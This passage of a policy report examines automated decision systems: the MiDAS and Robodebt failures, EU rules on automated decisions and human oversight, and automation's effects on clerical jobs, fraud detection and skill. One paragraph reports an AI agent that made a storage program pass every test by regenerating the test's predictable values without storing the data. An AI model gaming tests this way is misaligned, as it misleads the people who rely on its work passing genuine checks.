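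Appeals did little to limit the damage. People appealed only 4,955 of about 67,700 fraud findings, or 7%, and the agency eventually reversed about 70% of the rest. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found the agency had not properly notified people in 2014, so they couldn't appeal in time. It also reports that only 8% of appealed fraud findings were upheld, so even the few appeals were a clear warning that the findings were unreliable. Government Technology reports that officials should have known about the data problem more than a year before they stopped the automatic decisions.

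### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services made a similar mistake on a larger scale. In 2015 it began a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits going back to 2010. The scheme averaged a person's income over a whole tax year and compared the average with the income they had reported while receiving benefits. ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* describes this method and quotes Peter Whiteford, a professor of social policy who had warned about it in 2017.

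Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stops work to study and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. Averaged over the year, her income is A$500 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$6,500 although she reported her income correctly. Averaging works only for people whose earnings are steady all year, and many people who need benefits don't have steady earnings. Whiteford pointed out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that students were particularly exposed because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

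Before Robodebt, a mismatch with tax records was a reason for staff to investigate, for instance by asking an employer for pay records. The new scheme removed this step and left people to find old payslips and disprove the debt themselves, which was hard for those who had changed jobs or lost their records. If they didn't disprove it, the department could rely on the average.

Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people over four and a half years, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on the scheme in 2023. The official record of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme says that income averaging produced inaccurate results and broke the law on calculating income. Prime Minister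 Albanese's statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quotes the commission's description of the scheme as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

Like MiDAS, Robodebt had no independent check. Its formula misjudged people with irregular earnings wherever the department applied it, so processing more cases harmed more people. Many of the errors were impossible to reverse fully. The commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

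The department had plenty of feedback but did not act on it. Tribunals repeatedly ruled against averaging, but each ruling settled only one person's debt, and the department kept using the formula. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview from Australia's financial regulator, APRA, notes that the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 but the government kept it going until November 2019. The commission made 57 recommendations, including one for a body with the power to monitor automated decisions, according to The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme*.

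### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Automatically refusing an online loan application counts, for example, but matching one company's invoice to another's order doesn't, because it decides nothing about an individual.

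The article has three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision that is necessary for a contract with the person, that EU or national law authorises, or that the person has explicitly agreed to. Even then, the person must be able to give their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

Organisations might try to avoid the rule by having the software only recommend a decision. The EU Court of Justice's judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) largely ruled out one version of this. A woman identified as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA gave her the score but, citing trade secrecy, would not disclose what went into it or how it weighted each factor. It said that its customers made the actual decisions.

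The CJEU ruled that SCHUFA's score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks almost always refused a consumer's loan application when the score was too low. The CJEU reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score, and the bank generally couldn't explain it because it wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The CJEU also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains.

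The ruling concerned a score that one company passed to another, so it doesn't settle whether Article 22 applies when a firm's own clerk approves the software's recommendations. But if the clerk almost always follows them, the software determines the outcome much as the score did. A firm that relies on such a clerk's approval to stay outside Article 22 is taking a legal risk.

Article 22 might not have prevented a scheme like Robodebt in Europe, because a government can pass a law authorising automated decisions if the law contains suitable safeguards. According to the CJEU, these include measures to minimise errors and the right to human intervention. But that right helps only people who use it, and in Michigan 93% of fraud findings were not appealed.

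Article 22 may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending it in a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the amendment would no longer treat Article 22 as a prohibition with limited exceptions. A later draft by the Council of the EU (2026), which represents national governments, keeps the right but specifies that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. An online lender could then rely on the contract exception more easily. The Council agreed its negotiating position in October 2026, but White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations could not begin until the European Parliament had agreed its own. The original Article 22 applies until the negotiations finish.

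### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers how companies build AI systems as well as the decisions those systems produce. Article 14 requires the developer of a high-risk system to design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They should also remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. High-risk uses include screening job applications, judging whether someone is creditworthy, and granting or reclaiming public benefits.

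The amount of oversight Article 14 requires depends on the risk, how autonomous the system is and how an organisation uses it. Supervising the system can therefore be enough, and a person doesn't generally have to approve each case. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties do not apply yet. On 29 June 2026, the Council adopted an amendment postponing them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* describes the agreement behind the amendment. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit and benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery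 and medical devices.

Even after Article 14 starts to apply, it probably won't cover a system like Robodebt. The Act's definition of AI is meant to exclude software that only carries out rules written by people, and averaging a year's income is such a rule. Article 22, by contrast, covers automated processing of personal data however simple the program is.

### Health-insurance denials in California

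California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, is narrower. Health insurers may not let software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may make those decisions. Insurers may still let software approve treatment.

This rule is one-sided because the two kinds of error harm different parties. The insurer loses money when its software wrongly approves a scan, so it has every reason to improve the software. If the software wrongly refuses one, the patient may go without treatment, and the insurer may never learn of the mistake. If, for example, 90% of requests are straightforward approvals, the insurer can automate all of those and still have a clinician look at every possible refusal.

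The law also requires the software to consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances, not only group data. MiDAS and Robodebt would both have failed a similar test, because each used an average instead of the actual figure for a particular week or fortnight.

The law doesn't cover employers that pay for their staff's health care themselves instead of buying insurance, because federal law largely shields those plans from state insurance rules. The law also sets no minimum time for a review. A doctor who signs 300 refusals in an hour spends an average of 12 seconds on each, which is too little time to read the patient's file.

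### Does requiring a human overseer help?

The public-policy scholar Ben Green (2021) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that such policies can make matters worse. He cites evidence suggesting that people can't provide the required oversight, partly because they rely too much on the software and partly because they are bad at judging when to overrule it. He argues that the requirement therefore makes a flawed system look safe without correcting it. An agency can answer critics by pointing to the person who signs off, and if something goes wrong, that person may take the blame instead of the agency or the company that sold the software.

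Michigan's records show that investigators worked on 22,589 of the fraud findings made with its MiDAS program, and the agency still reversed 44% of them. Averaged wages were the most common reason in the reversals the agency analysed, so staff had often accepted the program's faulty reasoning. Michigan could truthfully have said in 2014 that these cases had human oversight, but that would have been little help to the people accused.

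The same figures also suggest that human investigation reduced errors. The reversal rate was 85% where the program had acted alone, nearly twice the 44% rate where investigators were involved. If investigators had brought the rate down to 44% in the automated cases too, the state would have made about 16,500 fewer wrong accusations. The comparison is limited because the cases that went to investigators may have differed from the start. But investigation very likely made some difference, since 15% of the later reversals in staff-handled cases came after the agency reached the claimant and learned something new.

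Green also cites evidence from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff answering calls about possible child abuse used a computer-generated risk score. A technical fault made some scores wrong, and the staff were less likely to follow those scores than correct ones. They had spoken to the caller and could look at other records, so they had some basis for doubting a score.

Requiring a person to review decisions slows the system down, which limits harm even if the reviewer catches few errors. A department whose staff can investigate 20,000 debts a year can't wrongly accuse 400,000 people before anyone stops it. But this is an expensive way to limit harm, and a cap on the number of automatic decisions would have the same effect without giving the false impression that someone had checked them.

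Green doesn't propose removing people from these decisions. He wants an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the plan. For Robodebt, a test on a few hundred people whose fortnightly earnings were already known would have exposed the fault in the averaging. But somebody still has to establish the facts of each case, because an advance review of the system can't determine whether a particular claimant worked in a particular week. The reply therefore refutes the view that overseers are useless, but it doesn't answer Green's main demand that organisations show their overseers are effective before relying on them.

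### What a meaningful check needs

Reviewers need enough time to reach a different conclusion from the software's. Green told the Financial Times that overseers have many cases and tight schedules, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). Michigan had about 67,700 fraud findings over 22 months, or nearly 3,100 a month. At two hours each, investigating them all would have taken about 38 full-time staff. At $80,000 a year each, those staff would have cost about $5.6 million over that period, compared with the $20.8 million the state later set out to refund.

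The reviewer also needs information that the software did not use. An investigator who sees only the quarterly average will probably agree with the program, but weekly payslips would let them test its conclusion. Some of this information becomes available simply by waiting. In 7.5% of the reversals in staff-handled cases, the deciding information had arrived after the original decision. The person affected is often the best source, but only if the organisation explains what it suspects and why before it acts.

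A competent reviewer must know the rules as well as the software. Michigan's investigators needed to know that an overpayment is not fraud unless the claimant intended it, and Robodebt's staff needed to know that the law did not allow them to use averages in place of actual income. California's law similarly requires a reviewer who is competent in the patient's condition, since a dermatologist may lack the knowledge to judge a request for heart surgery.

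Finally, reviewers need the authority to overrule the software without having to justify every disagreement to a manager who is counting completed cases. An organisation can test whether they have this authority by planting errors in their cases. Reviewers also need a way to challenge the rule behind a decision. Australia's tribunals had full authority to overturn the individual debts that came before them, but the department kept issuing new ones based on the same formula. Someone who sees a pattern in such reversals needs to be able to stop the automated process.

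## What happens to routine jobs

Michigan's program let the state decide most of its fraud cases without an investigator. Automation like this affects jobs in three ways. Each case takes less human work, so fewer people can handle the same number of cases. The people who stay do a different mix of tasks, because the software now does some of their old ones. Each case also costs less, so customers may ask for more of them.

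### How the same software can cut or add jobs

Suppose a firm processes 10,000 expense claims a week for other companies. A clerk needs 10 minutes for each of the 6,000 simple claims and 15 minutes for each of the 4,000 difficult ones. That comes to 2,000 hours a week, or 50 clerks working 40 hours each. The firm then installs a loop that completes all the simple claims, which is a straight-through rate of 60%. The difficult claims still take 1,000 hours, so the firm needs only 25 clerks.

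It needs more than that if the number of claims grows. If a clerk costs $30 an hour and the loop costs 50 cents per claim, the average cost of a claim falls from $6 to $3.50. If the firm passes the whole saving on to its customers, the effect on jobs depends on the elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage rise in claims for each 1% cut in price.

| Elasticity of demand | Claims per week | Clerks needed |
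|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 13,100 | 33 |
| 1 | 17,100 | 43 |
| 1.5 | 22,400 | 56 |
| 2 | 29,400 | 73 |

The firm keeps all 50 clerks only if the elasticity is about 1.3. At an elasticity of 1, customers still spend $60,000 a week, but about $8,600 of it now pays for software instead of clerks.

Demand for much office work barely responds to price. A company doesn't receive more invoices because processing them has become cheaper. *where will call center workers go*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that customer service is similar because there is a fixed "lump of calls to answer". It puts the cost of a call at $2 to $10 with a person and pennies with an AI agent. The argument is probably too strong, since a company might offer support at night or make its phone number easier to find if calls cost less. A single firm can also grow by taking work from competitors, even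 if the industry's total work doesn't increase.

### Which tasks the software takes

Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that automation's effect on a job depends on which tasks the software removes. In their model, each occupation combines tasks that need different levels of expertise, and every worker must be able to do all the tasks that remain. If software removes the simplest tasks, the remaining work is harder on average and fewer people qualify for it, so pay rises and employment falls. Removing the expert tasks lets more people do the job, so pay falls and employment rises.

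They illustrate this with two US clerical jobs that computers changed heavily between 1980 and 2018. Pay figures are hourly and adjusted for inflation.

| | Accounting clerks | Stock and inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Work that computers took | Basic bookkeeping | Computing prices, compiling inventories |
| Work that remained | Solving problems, making decisions | Counting, stocking and weighing goods |
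| Employment | 1.62 million to 1.11 million | 538,000 to 1.48 million |
| Typical pay | $13.07 to $18.17 | $14.30 to $12.43 |

To test the idea on 303 occupations, Autor and Thompson measured expertise from the wording of official task descriptions. They treated a word as a sign of expertise if it is rare in ordinary writing and mostly belongs to one field. They then compared descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to see which tasks each occupation had lost or gained. When an occupation's average expertise rose by a tenth of a standard deviation over a decade, its pay typically rose by about 1.8% and its employment fell by about 5%, relative to other occupations.

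The number of tasks had a separate effect. A 10% increase in an occupation's tasks went with about 14% more employment, and occupations that lost tasks tended to shrink. If invoice clerks' simple cases go to a loop, the occupation is therefore likely to shrink for both reasons, although it may pay better. If software instead decided insurance claims and left claims assessors to collect documents, the assessors' pay would probably fall.

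The pattern is a weak guide to any particular job. By itself, the change in expertise explained only about 2% of the differences between occupations in employment growth and less than 4% of the differences in pay growth. Average pay can also rise without anyone getting a raise, because the lowest-paid clerks leave. Autor and Thompson could not determine how much of the pay effect came from such changes in who does the job. They also acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen because companies had all the bookkeeping they wanted, as in the first row of the claims example.

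### Accountants who use AI

Choi and Xie (2025), in *Human + AI in Accounting*, studied how AI affects accountants who already have it. They surveyed 277 accountants in November 2024 and March 2025, and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and mid-sized firms that used one company's AI software. The main results are in *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), a blog post that quotes the paper at length.

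| Measure | Accountants using AI, compared with others |
|---|---|
| Clients supported per week | 55% more |
| Share of time spent on data entry | 8.5 percentage points lower for heavy users, or about 3.5 hours a week |
| Number of separate accounts used to classify transactions | 12% higher |
| Time to close a month's books | 7.5 days shorter, down from about 21.6 days |

Heavy users spent more time communicating with clients and checking quality. But these results are correlations. The firms had chosen to use AI, and a well-run firm may both adopt new software early and close its books quickly. Almost all the surveyed accountants used the partner company's software, so they may not be typical. Only about 10% used AI daily and another 10% had never tried it, so a comparison of those two groups would include fewer than 30 people in each.

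Faster data entry alone can't easily explain the 55% figure. If data entry fell from 30% to 21.5% of an accountant's week with AI, the accountant would also have to spend over a quarter less time per client on everything else to support 55% more clients in the same hours. AI may have sped up that work too, but AI users may also have had smaller or simpler clients.

Choi and Xie added an experiment to address the selection problem. They planned to randomly assign 50 accountants to work with AI and 50 to work without it. In a pilot, the accountants with AI classified transactions faster and more accurately. This is better evidence that AI helps with that task, but it doesn't establish that AI lets an accountant take on 55% more clients or close the books a week sooner.

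Experienced accountants gained more from AI. Compared with less experienced colleagues, they used it more for simple work, such as classifying transactions, and less for accruals (income and costs that belong to a month in which no money changed hands). Murray (2025) reports in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff* that senior staff stepped in when the software's confidence score dropped, while junior staff more often accepted suggestions flagged as uncertain. The researchers told CFO Dive that less experienced accountants may also underuse good suggestions. A confidence score is therefore a weaker safeguard when the reader is new to the work.

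Less experienced workers can also gain the most from AI assistance, as they did in a 2025 study of customer support. The assistance raised the number of problems staff solved per hour by 15%, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Accounting may differ because an accountant has to notice when a plausible category is wrong, while a beginner in customer support can benefit from a suggested reply that is just good enough.

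Choi and Xie conclude that AI augments accountants and need not displace them, but they did not measure whether firms employed fewer accountants. If each accountant really could support 55% more clients and the number of clients stayed the same, firms would need about 35% fewer accountants. In the survey, 37% of accountants were worried about job stability.

### Why call-centre jobs can fall worldwide and grow in the Philippines

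Call centres offer more direct evidence on employment. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, reports that worldwide call-centre employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment has fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, after growing in every earlier quarter since 2009. The decline is still much smaller than the 39% cut in operator time in T-Tech's trial.

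The decline began in high-income countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment kept pace with other office work until ChatGPT launched, then stalled or fell while other office work continued to grow. A general slump in office hiring can't explain that difference, though the timing alone doesn't prove that AI caused it.

The Philippines is an exception. The country's industry association reported that contact centres and business-process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, bringing their total to 1.68 million, according to a Straits Times column by the economist JC Punongbayan.

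The world total can fall while one country gains jobs. Suppose rich countries had 3 million call-centre workers and lost 10%, while the Philippines started with 1.6 million and gained 60,000. The combined total would fall by 240,000, or about 5%. The two sources also measure different things. The Philippine figure includes business-process work as well as call centres. It also covers 2025, whereas Revelio Labs found the steepest drop in its most recent quarter.

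AI may even help some countries gain call-centre work. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that labour is easier to trade between countries when language is less of a barrier. The co-founder of Sanas, whose software changes call-centre workers' accents as they speak, says it has helped create thousands of jobs in India, according to eSkill's *AI is overtaking contact centers. What’s left for human agents?*. Sanas has an obvious interest in making that claim. Moving work abroad could help explain why the fall in jobs began in rich countries, but it could explain a fall in the world total only if the new employers need fewer people for the same calls.

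Automation may have displaced some workers in the Philippines even though employment there grew, since it might have grown faster without automation. The wider industry, which includes IT services, has cut its employment target for 2028 from 2.5 million to at most 2.14 million. Punongbayan sees this partly as a correction of an ambitious plan, because the old target would have required growth of about 9.6% a year. US proposals to keep call-centre work at home could also reduce Philippine hiring, independently of AI.

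Workers who leave call centres rarely move into better jobs. According to Revelio Labs, only 10.8% of those in middle-income countries who found other work went into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay rose by 7% to 13%. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

### What happened to telephone operators

In 1920, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for American women. Operators connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Over the next 20 years, AT&T installed equipment that let callers dial for themselves in more than half of the US network.

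AT&T switched to dial service one city at a time, and similar towns sometimes switched many years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial service in 1924, while Lowell, ten miles away, got it in 1939. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) used these differences and census records to compare women in cities that had and had not switched. After a switch, the number of young women working as operators in a city immediately fell by 50% to 80%.

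Women who were already telephone operators suffered most. Ten years later, those in cities that had switched to automation were about 8 percentage points less likely to be operators than those elsewhere, after allowing for changes among similar women in the same cities. Operators aged 26 or older were also about 7 points less likely to be working. Those who had jobs tended to be in lower-paying occupations. In a 1933 government survey of 78 operators who had lost their jobs, 51 had work a year later, 18 of them with the telephone company. Many had been unemployed in between and earned less than before.

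Young women who entered the labour market after the switch were no less likely to have jobs than they would have been without it. More of them became secretaries or worked in restaurants. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) found in *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers* that working women aged 19 to 22 had jobs with similar pay, while those aged 16 to 18 were more likely to be in lower-paying ones.

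The number of operators in the telephone industry rose from about 135,000 in 1920 to 182,000 in 1930, because the network was growing and many cities still used switchboards. It fell to 153,000 by 1940. The decline was much steeper for new entrants. Young, white, American-born women made up 69% of operators in 1920 but 28% in 1940, as older women stayed in the job and companies hired fewer young ones.

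It is uncertain whether clerks today would find other work as easily. Feigenbaum and Gross found that automation hurt employment more in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression, when other employers had less need for young women. Dial telephones also replaced only one occupation, whereas AI can do parts of many office jobs at once, including much of the secretarial work that employed women who might otherwise have become operators.

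### Are young workers losing their first office jobs?

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for a similar fall in entry-level hiring using records from ADP, the largest US payroll software company. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to less exposed ones. Employment of experienced workers in the exposed occupations remained stable. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI automates work instead of assisting with it. These occupations include both customer service and software engineering, so the result is not specific to clerks.

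The comparison controls for changes that affect a whole firm, such as a fall in sales, and the result holds when the researchers exclude technology companies. The result could still reflect something that affects exposed occupations more than others within the same firm. The Straits Times reports that an August 2026 update, with data through June, still found young workers in exposed occupations lagging behind, largely because of weaker hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the results as early and descriptive, not causal estimates.

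A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US also points to changes in hiring. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report that the US has about 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its recent average, but it hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

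The report's researchers say higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed. The gap of 1.5 million jobs is measured against a projected trend, so it would be smaller if white-collar employment had been due to grow more slowly anyway.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) provides the main contrary evidence. Fairlie and Wu used a large US government household survey to study unemployment in June, July and August 2026. Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when they also counted people who wanted a job but were not looking for one.

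Both sets of findings can be true. If a graduate can't get a job processing insurance claims and works in a restaurant instead, employment in exposed occupations falls but unemployment doesn't rise. The same thing happened when young women could no longer become telephone operators. One of Fairlie and Wu's comparisons could also miss an effect on clerical work. Many young clerks don't have degrees, so if AI reduced hiring of young people both with and without degrees, the gap between the two groups might not change.

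There is fairly strong evidence that young people are finding it harder to enter occupations exposed to AI, but weaker evidence that AI is the main reason. A study that followed firms before and after they automated a specific kind of clerical work, and compared them with similar firms that did not, would help separate the effects of AI from those of interest rates and earlier overhiring.

### Handling exceptions as a job

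In the expense-claims example, the 25 remaining clerks spend the whole day on exceptions. Their work is harder on average, as it became for T-Tech's operators and the postal keyers. Autor and Thompson (2026) write in *Beyond Job Displacement* that such a change "winnows out less expert workers".

Harder cases don't always require more expertise. Someone who decides which of two contradictory invoices is right needs to know accounting, but someone who types an address the machine couldn't read needs much less training. By Autor and Thompson's reasoning, the invoice job should pay better than the mixed job it replaced, while the address job may pay the same or less. Direct evidence on exception handlers' pay is scarce. eSkill, a vendor rather than an independent source, cites a Gartner survey in which 85% of customer-service leaders were expanding their staff's responsibilities, which may not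 raise their staff's pay.

There is also little direct evidence on whether managers time this work more closely, but an old target can easily become unfair. Suppose a clerk completed five claims an hour with the original mix but can complete only four an hour when they are all exceptions. A manager who keeps the old target allows 12 minutes for cases that need 15. The clerk also loses the simple claims that gave them a break between difficult ones.

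The workload also becomes less predictable. Suppose a new receipt format makes another 1,000 simple claims a week difficult. Before automation, the extra five minutes for each claim would have added about 4% to the work of 50 clerks. With the loop in place, all the work on those claims is new to the 25 remaining clerks, so their workload rises by 25%.

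## Relieving drudgery against keeping oversight

In the expense-claims example, the clerks who keep their jobs no longer handle simple claims, and few would ask for that work back. Sparing people drudgery is a benefit apart from any saving in wages. But clerks used to read every claim, and now nobody reads 60% of them.

### What makes work drudgery

Work becomes drudgery when it is repetitive, leaves the worker little control and seems to serve little purpose. A baker repeats the same movements every morning but can change the recipe and watch people enjoy the bread. A clerk who copies 400 forms a day must follow a fixed order and never learns what anyone does with them.

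Lack of control may even damage health. The Whitehall II study, which began following about 10,000 British civil servants in the 1980s, found that those with little control over their work were more likely to develop heart disease. Many of them also had junior jobs and lower pay, so it is hard to isolate the effect of control.

Monotony also lowers the quality of the work. People in Mackworth's experiments missed more signals after half an hour, and a clerk's day is much longer. Even fresh and careful people make many errors, as the junior accountants in Mercor's study did. A fair comparison therefore compares the automated loop with the work clerks actually produce rather than with perfect work.

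*Occupational Fraud 2026*, a report from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases in which people defrauded their own employers, with a median loss of $104,000. More than half of these frauds occurred because the organisation lacked internal controls or someone overrode them.

### What workers want automated

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations. Participants rated tasks in their own jobs from 1 to 5 by how much they wanted an AI system to do the whole task. Before rating a task, they considered whether they enjoyed it and whether automating it might threaten their job.

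Workers gave 46.1% of the 844 tasks an average rating above 3 ("moderately"). Only 7.1% of tasks averaged 4 or more, and 6.2% averaged 2 or less. Workers were somewhat less keen to give up tasks they enjoyed. When they gave a rating of 3 or higher, their reasons included freeing time for more valuable work (69% of responses), the task being repetitive (47%) and the task being stressful (26%).

Workers who want AI to do a task may still want a person to oversee it. Shao and colleagues also asked workers how much human involvement their tasks needed, and asked 52 AI experts the same question. For 47.5% of tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary. In spoken interviews, only 16.5% of workers described AI handling part of their work entirely by itself.

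The survey ran from January to May 2025, when agents were much weaker, and recruited people online. The most popular reason respondents gave for automation, that it frees up time, also applies only if they still have a job in which to use that time. A call-centre worker who escapes the drudgery but has to take a lower-paid job elsewhere may not feel relieved.

### What routine workers notice

Rita Crundwell, the comptroller of Dixon, Illinois, stole $53.7 million from the city over two decades, according to *Former Dixon Comptroller Rita Crundwell Sentenced To Nearly 20 Years*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Illinois. The city has only about 16,000 people. She moved the money through a secret bank account in the city's name and forged 159 invoices to show the auditors.

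In 2011, Crundwell took 12 weeks of unpaid leave on top of her usual four weeks of holiday. While she was away, the city clerk, Kathe Swanson, asked the banks for statements so she could prepare the monthly treasurer's report. One statement was for an account she had never seen. Shaw Local's *Dixon mayor, clerk endured 6 months of silence* (2012) reports that Swanson told the mayor she couldn't connect it to anything the city was doing. The mayor reported the account to the FBI.

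Software that matched payments to invoices would have approved Crundwell's payments, because the forged invoices matched. But the case also shows the risk of relying on staff to notice fraud. Crundwell sometimes had other employees collect the city's mail and set hers aside, including the secret account's statements, and the theft continued for 20 years. Software that got a list of every account in the city's name directly from the banks might have exposed the theft in the first month. Swanson uncovered it because she obtained records Crundwell had not selected for her.

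People also caught part of a bank theft in February 2016. Hackers broke into Bangladesh Bank's systems and sent the Federal Reserve Bank of New York 35 requests to transfer the bank's money. SWIFT, the network banks use for payment messages, authenticated the requests, and the Fed approved five of them, worth $101 million (Fortune, 2016). Four of these payments, worth about $81 million, reached the Philippines.

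The fifth was for $20 million to a Sri Lankan charity. The hackers misspelled "foundation" as "fandation", which led Deutsche Bank to query the payment as it passed through, according to Fortune (2016). The receiving bank in Sri Lanka had also asked for more verification because the payment seemed too large for the country, Daily Sabah (2016) reports. Bangladesh Bank got that money back.

The authentication procedure didn't require anyone to consider the spelling or whether the amount made sense. But a formal check did more to stop the fraud than people did. The Fed blocked the other 30 requests because they were flagged for a sanctions review, and only later suspected fraud. A current AI agent could also notice a misspelling if it had the whole message and a way to raise a doubt.

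Fraud statistics suggest that this kind of noticing is common. In ACFE's cases, tips revealed 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the second most common method. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so they helped reveal about 24% of the frauds. The figures don't show how many of those employees did routine work, and they leave out frauds that nobody detected. Automated monitoring revealed far fewer frauds than tips but tended to find them earlier, typically after 7 months rather than 12.

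*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) explains why a written procedure can't completely replace this knowledge. The paper is about software, where written requirements only approximate what people want and experienced developers fill in the rest. In one example, an agent asked to speed up a data storage program made it six times faster by regenerating the test's predictable values instead of storing them, and it passed every test. Nobody had thought to write down that the program must store the data it receives. People often discover such a rule only when someone breaks it, as a company might after an agent pays its first four-figure refund.

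### Discretion and refusal

Routine workers can also bend a rule that would produce an absurd result, or refuse an improper order. If carrying out an order takes ten clerks, and each has a 10% chance of objecting, there is about a 65% chance that at least one will object. If one person runs a loop that does the same work, the chance is 10%.

This overstates the protection, because clerks who fear the same manager may all stay silent. Clerks can also use their discretion to favour friends or treat similar people differently. A large staff doesn't guarantee that an organisation will stop doing something unlawful, as Robodebt showed. Still, automation reduces the number of people whose cooperation a dishonest manager needs.

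### Where future checkers would learn

People usually learn to recognise a bad invoice by processing ordinary ones. Catalini and colleagues argue that automating junior work therefore removes the training of the people who will later have to check the machines, a problem they call the Missing Junior Loop. In their model, society's stock of expertise changes according to

change in expertise = learning rate × education^γ × (routine work + σ × simulated practice)^(1 − γ) − expertise lost over time

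Here γ is the importance of theory relative to practice, between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.3, people learn the job mostly by doing it, and cutting routine work by 80% eventually reduces expertise by about 68%. If γ is 0.7, the same cut reduces it by 38%. In both cases, education alone can't prevent the decline. The parameter σ measures how well simulated practice substitutes for real work. If σ is 0.5, replacing 80 hours of real work takes 160 hours of simulated practice.

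Experts may also train their own replacements. Each time they correct the software, as T-Tech's operators did, they create an example it can learn from. Catalini and colleagues call this the Codifier's Curse. An individual expert has little reason to refuse the work, because someone else will take the pay.

The evidence supports some steps of the argument better than others. Young people are finding it harder to enter occupations exposed to AI, although AI may not be the main cause. Experienced accountants are also more likely than junior ones to step in when the software is uncertain, which fits the idea that practice makes people better checkers. Evidence is missing on people who have checked a system's work but never done that work themselves. MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* suggests future research on how organisations should prepare for accountants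 who have never worked without AI.

The model probably exaggerates how much drudgery teaches people, because it doesn't distinguish between varied cases and nearly identical ones. A clerk learns very little from the thousandth nearly identical invoice. Handling exceptions is also practice, and it often teaches more than routine cases do. But a beginner may need some easy cases before the hard ones make sense.

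Simulated practice could supply those easy cases. A company has thousands of old invoices with known outcomes, and it can mix in rare faults that a trainee might otherwise wait years to see. At ten minutes each, including feedback, 200 cases would take about 33 hours, or roughly $830 of a trainee's time at $25 an hour. This practice seems well suited to teaching trainees to match records and spot common errors, but less suited to teaching them to question an evasive supplier. Old cases also can't include a fraud that nobody has discovered. No study cited here compares office workers trained on archived cases with those trained on the job, so σ is a guess.

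### Does skill fade when AI helps?

Bainbridge warned that operators lose skills they no longer use. Some of the most direct evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Zhou (2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight possible growths. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. It covered 1,443 procedures by 19 doctors, each of whom had already done more than 2,000.

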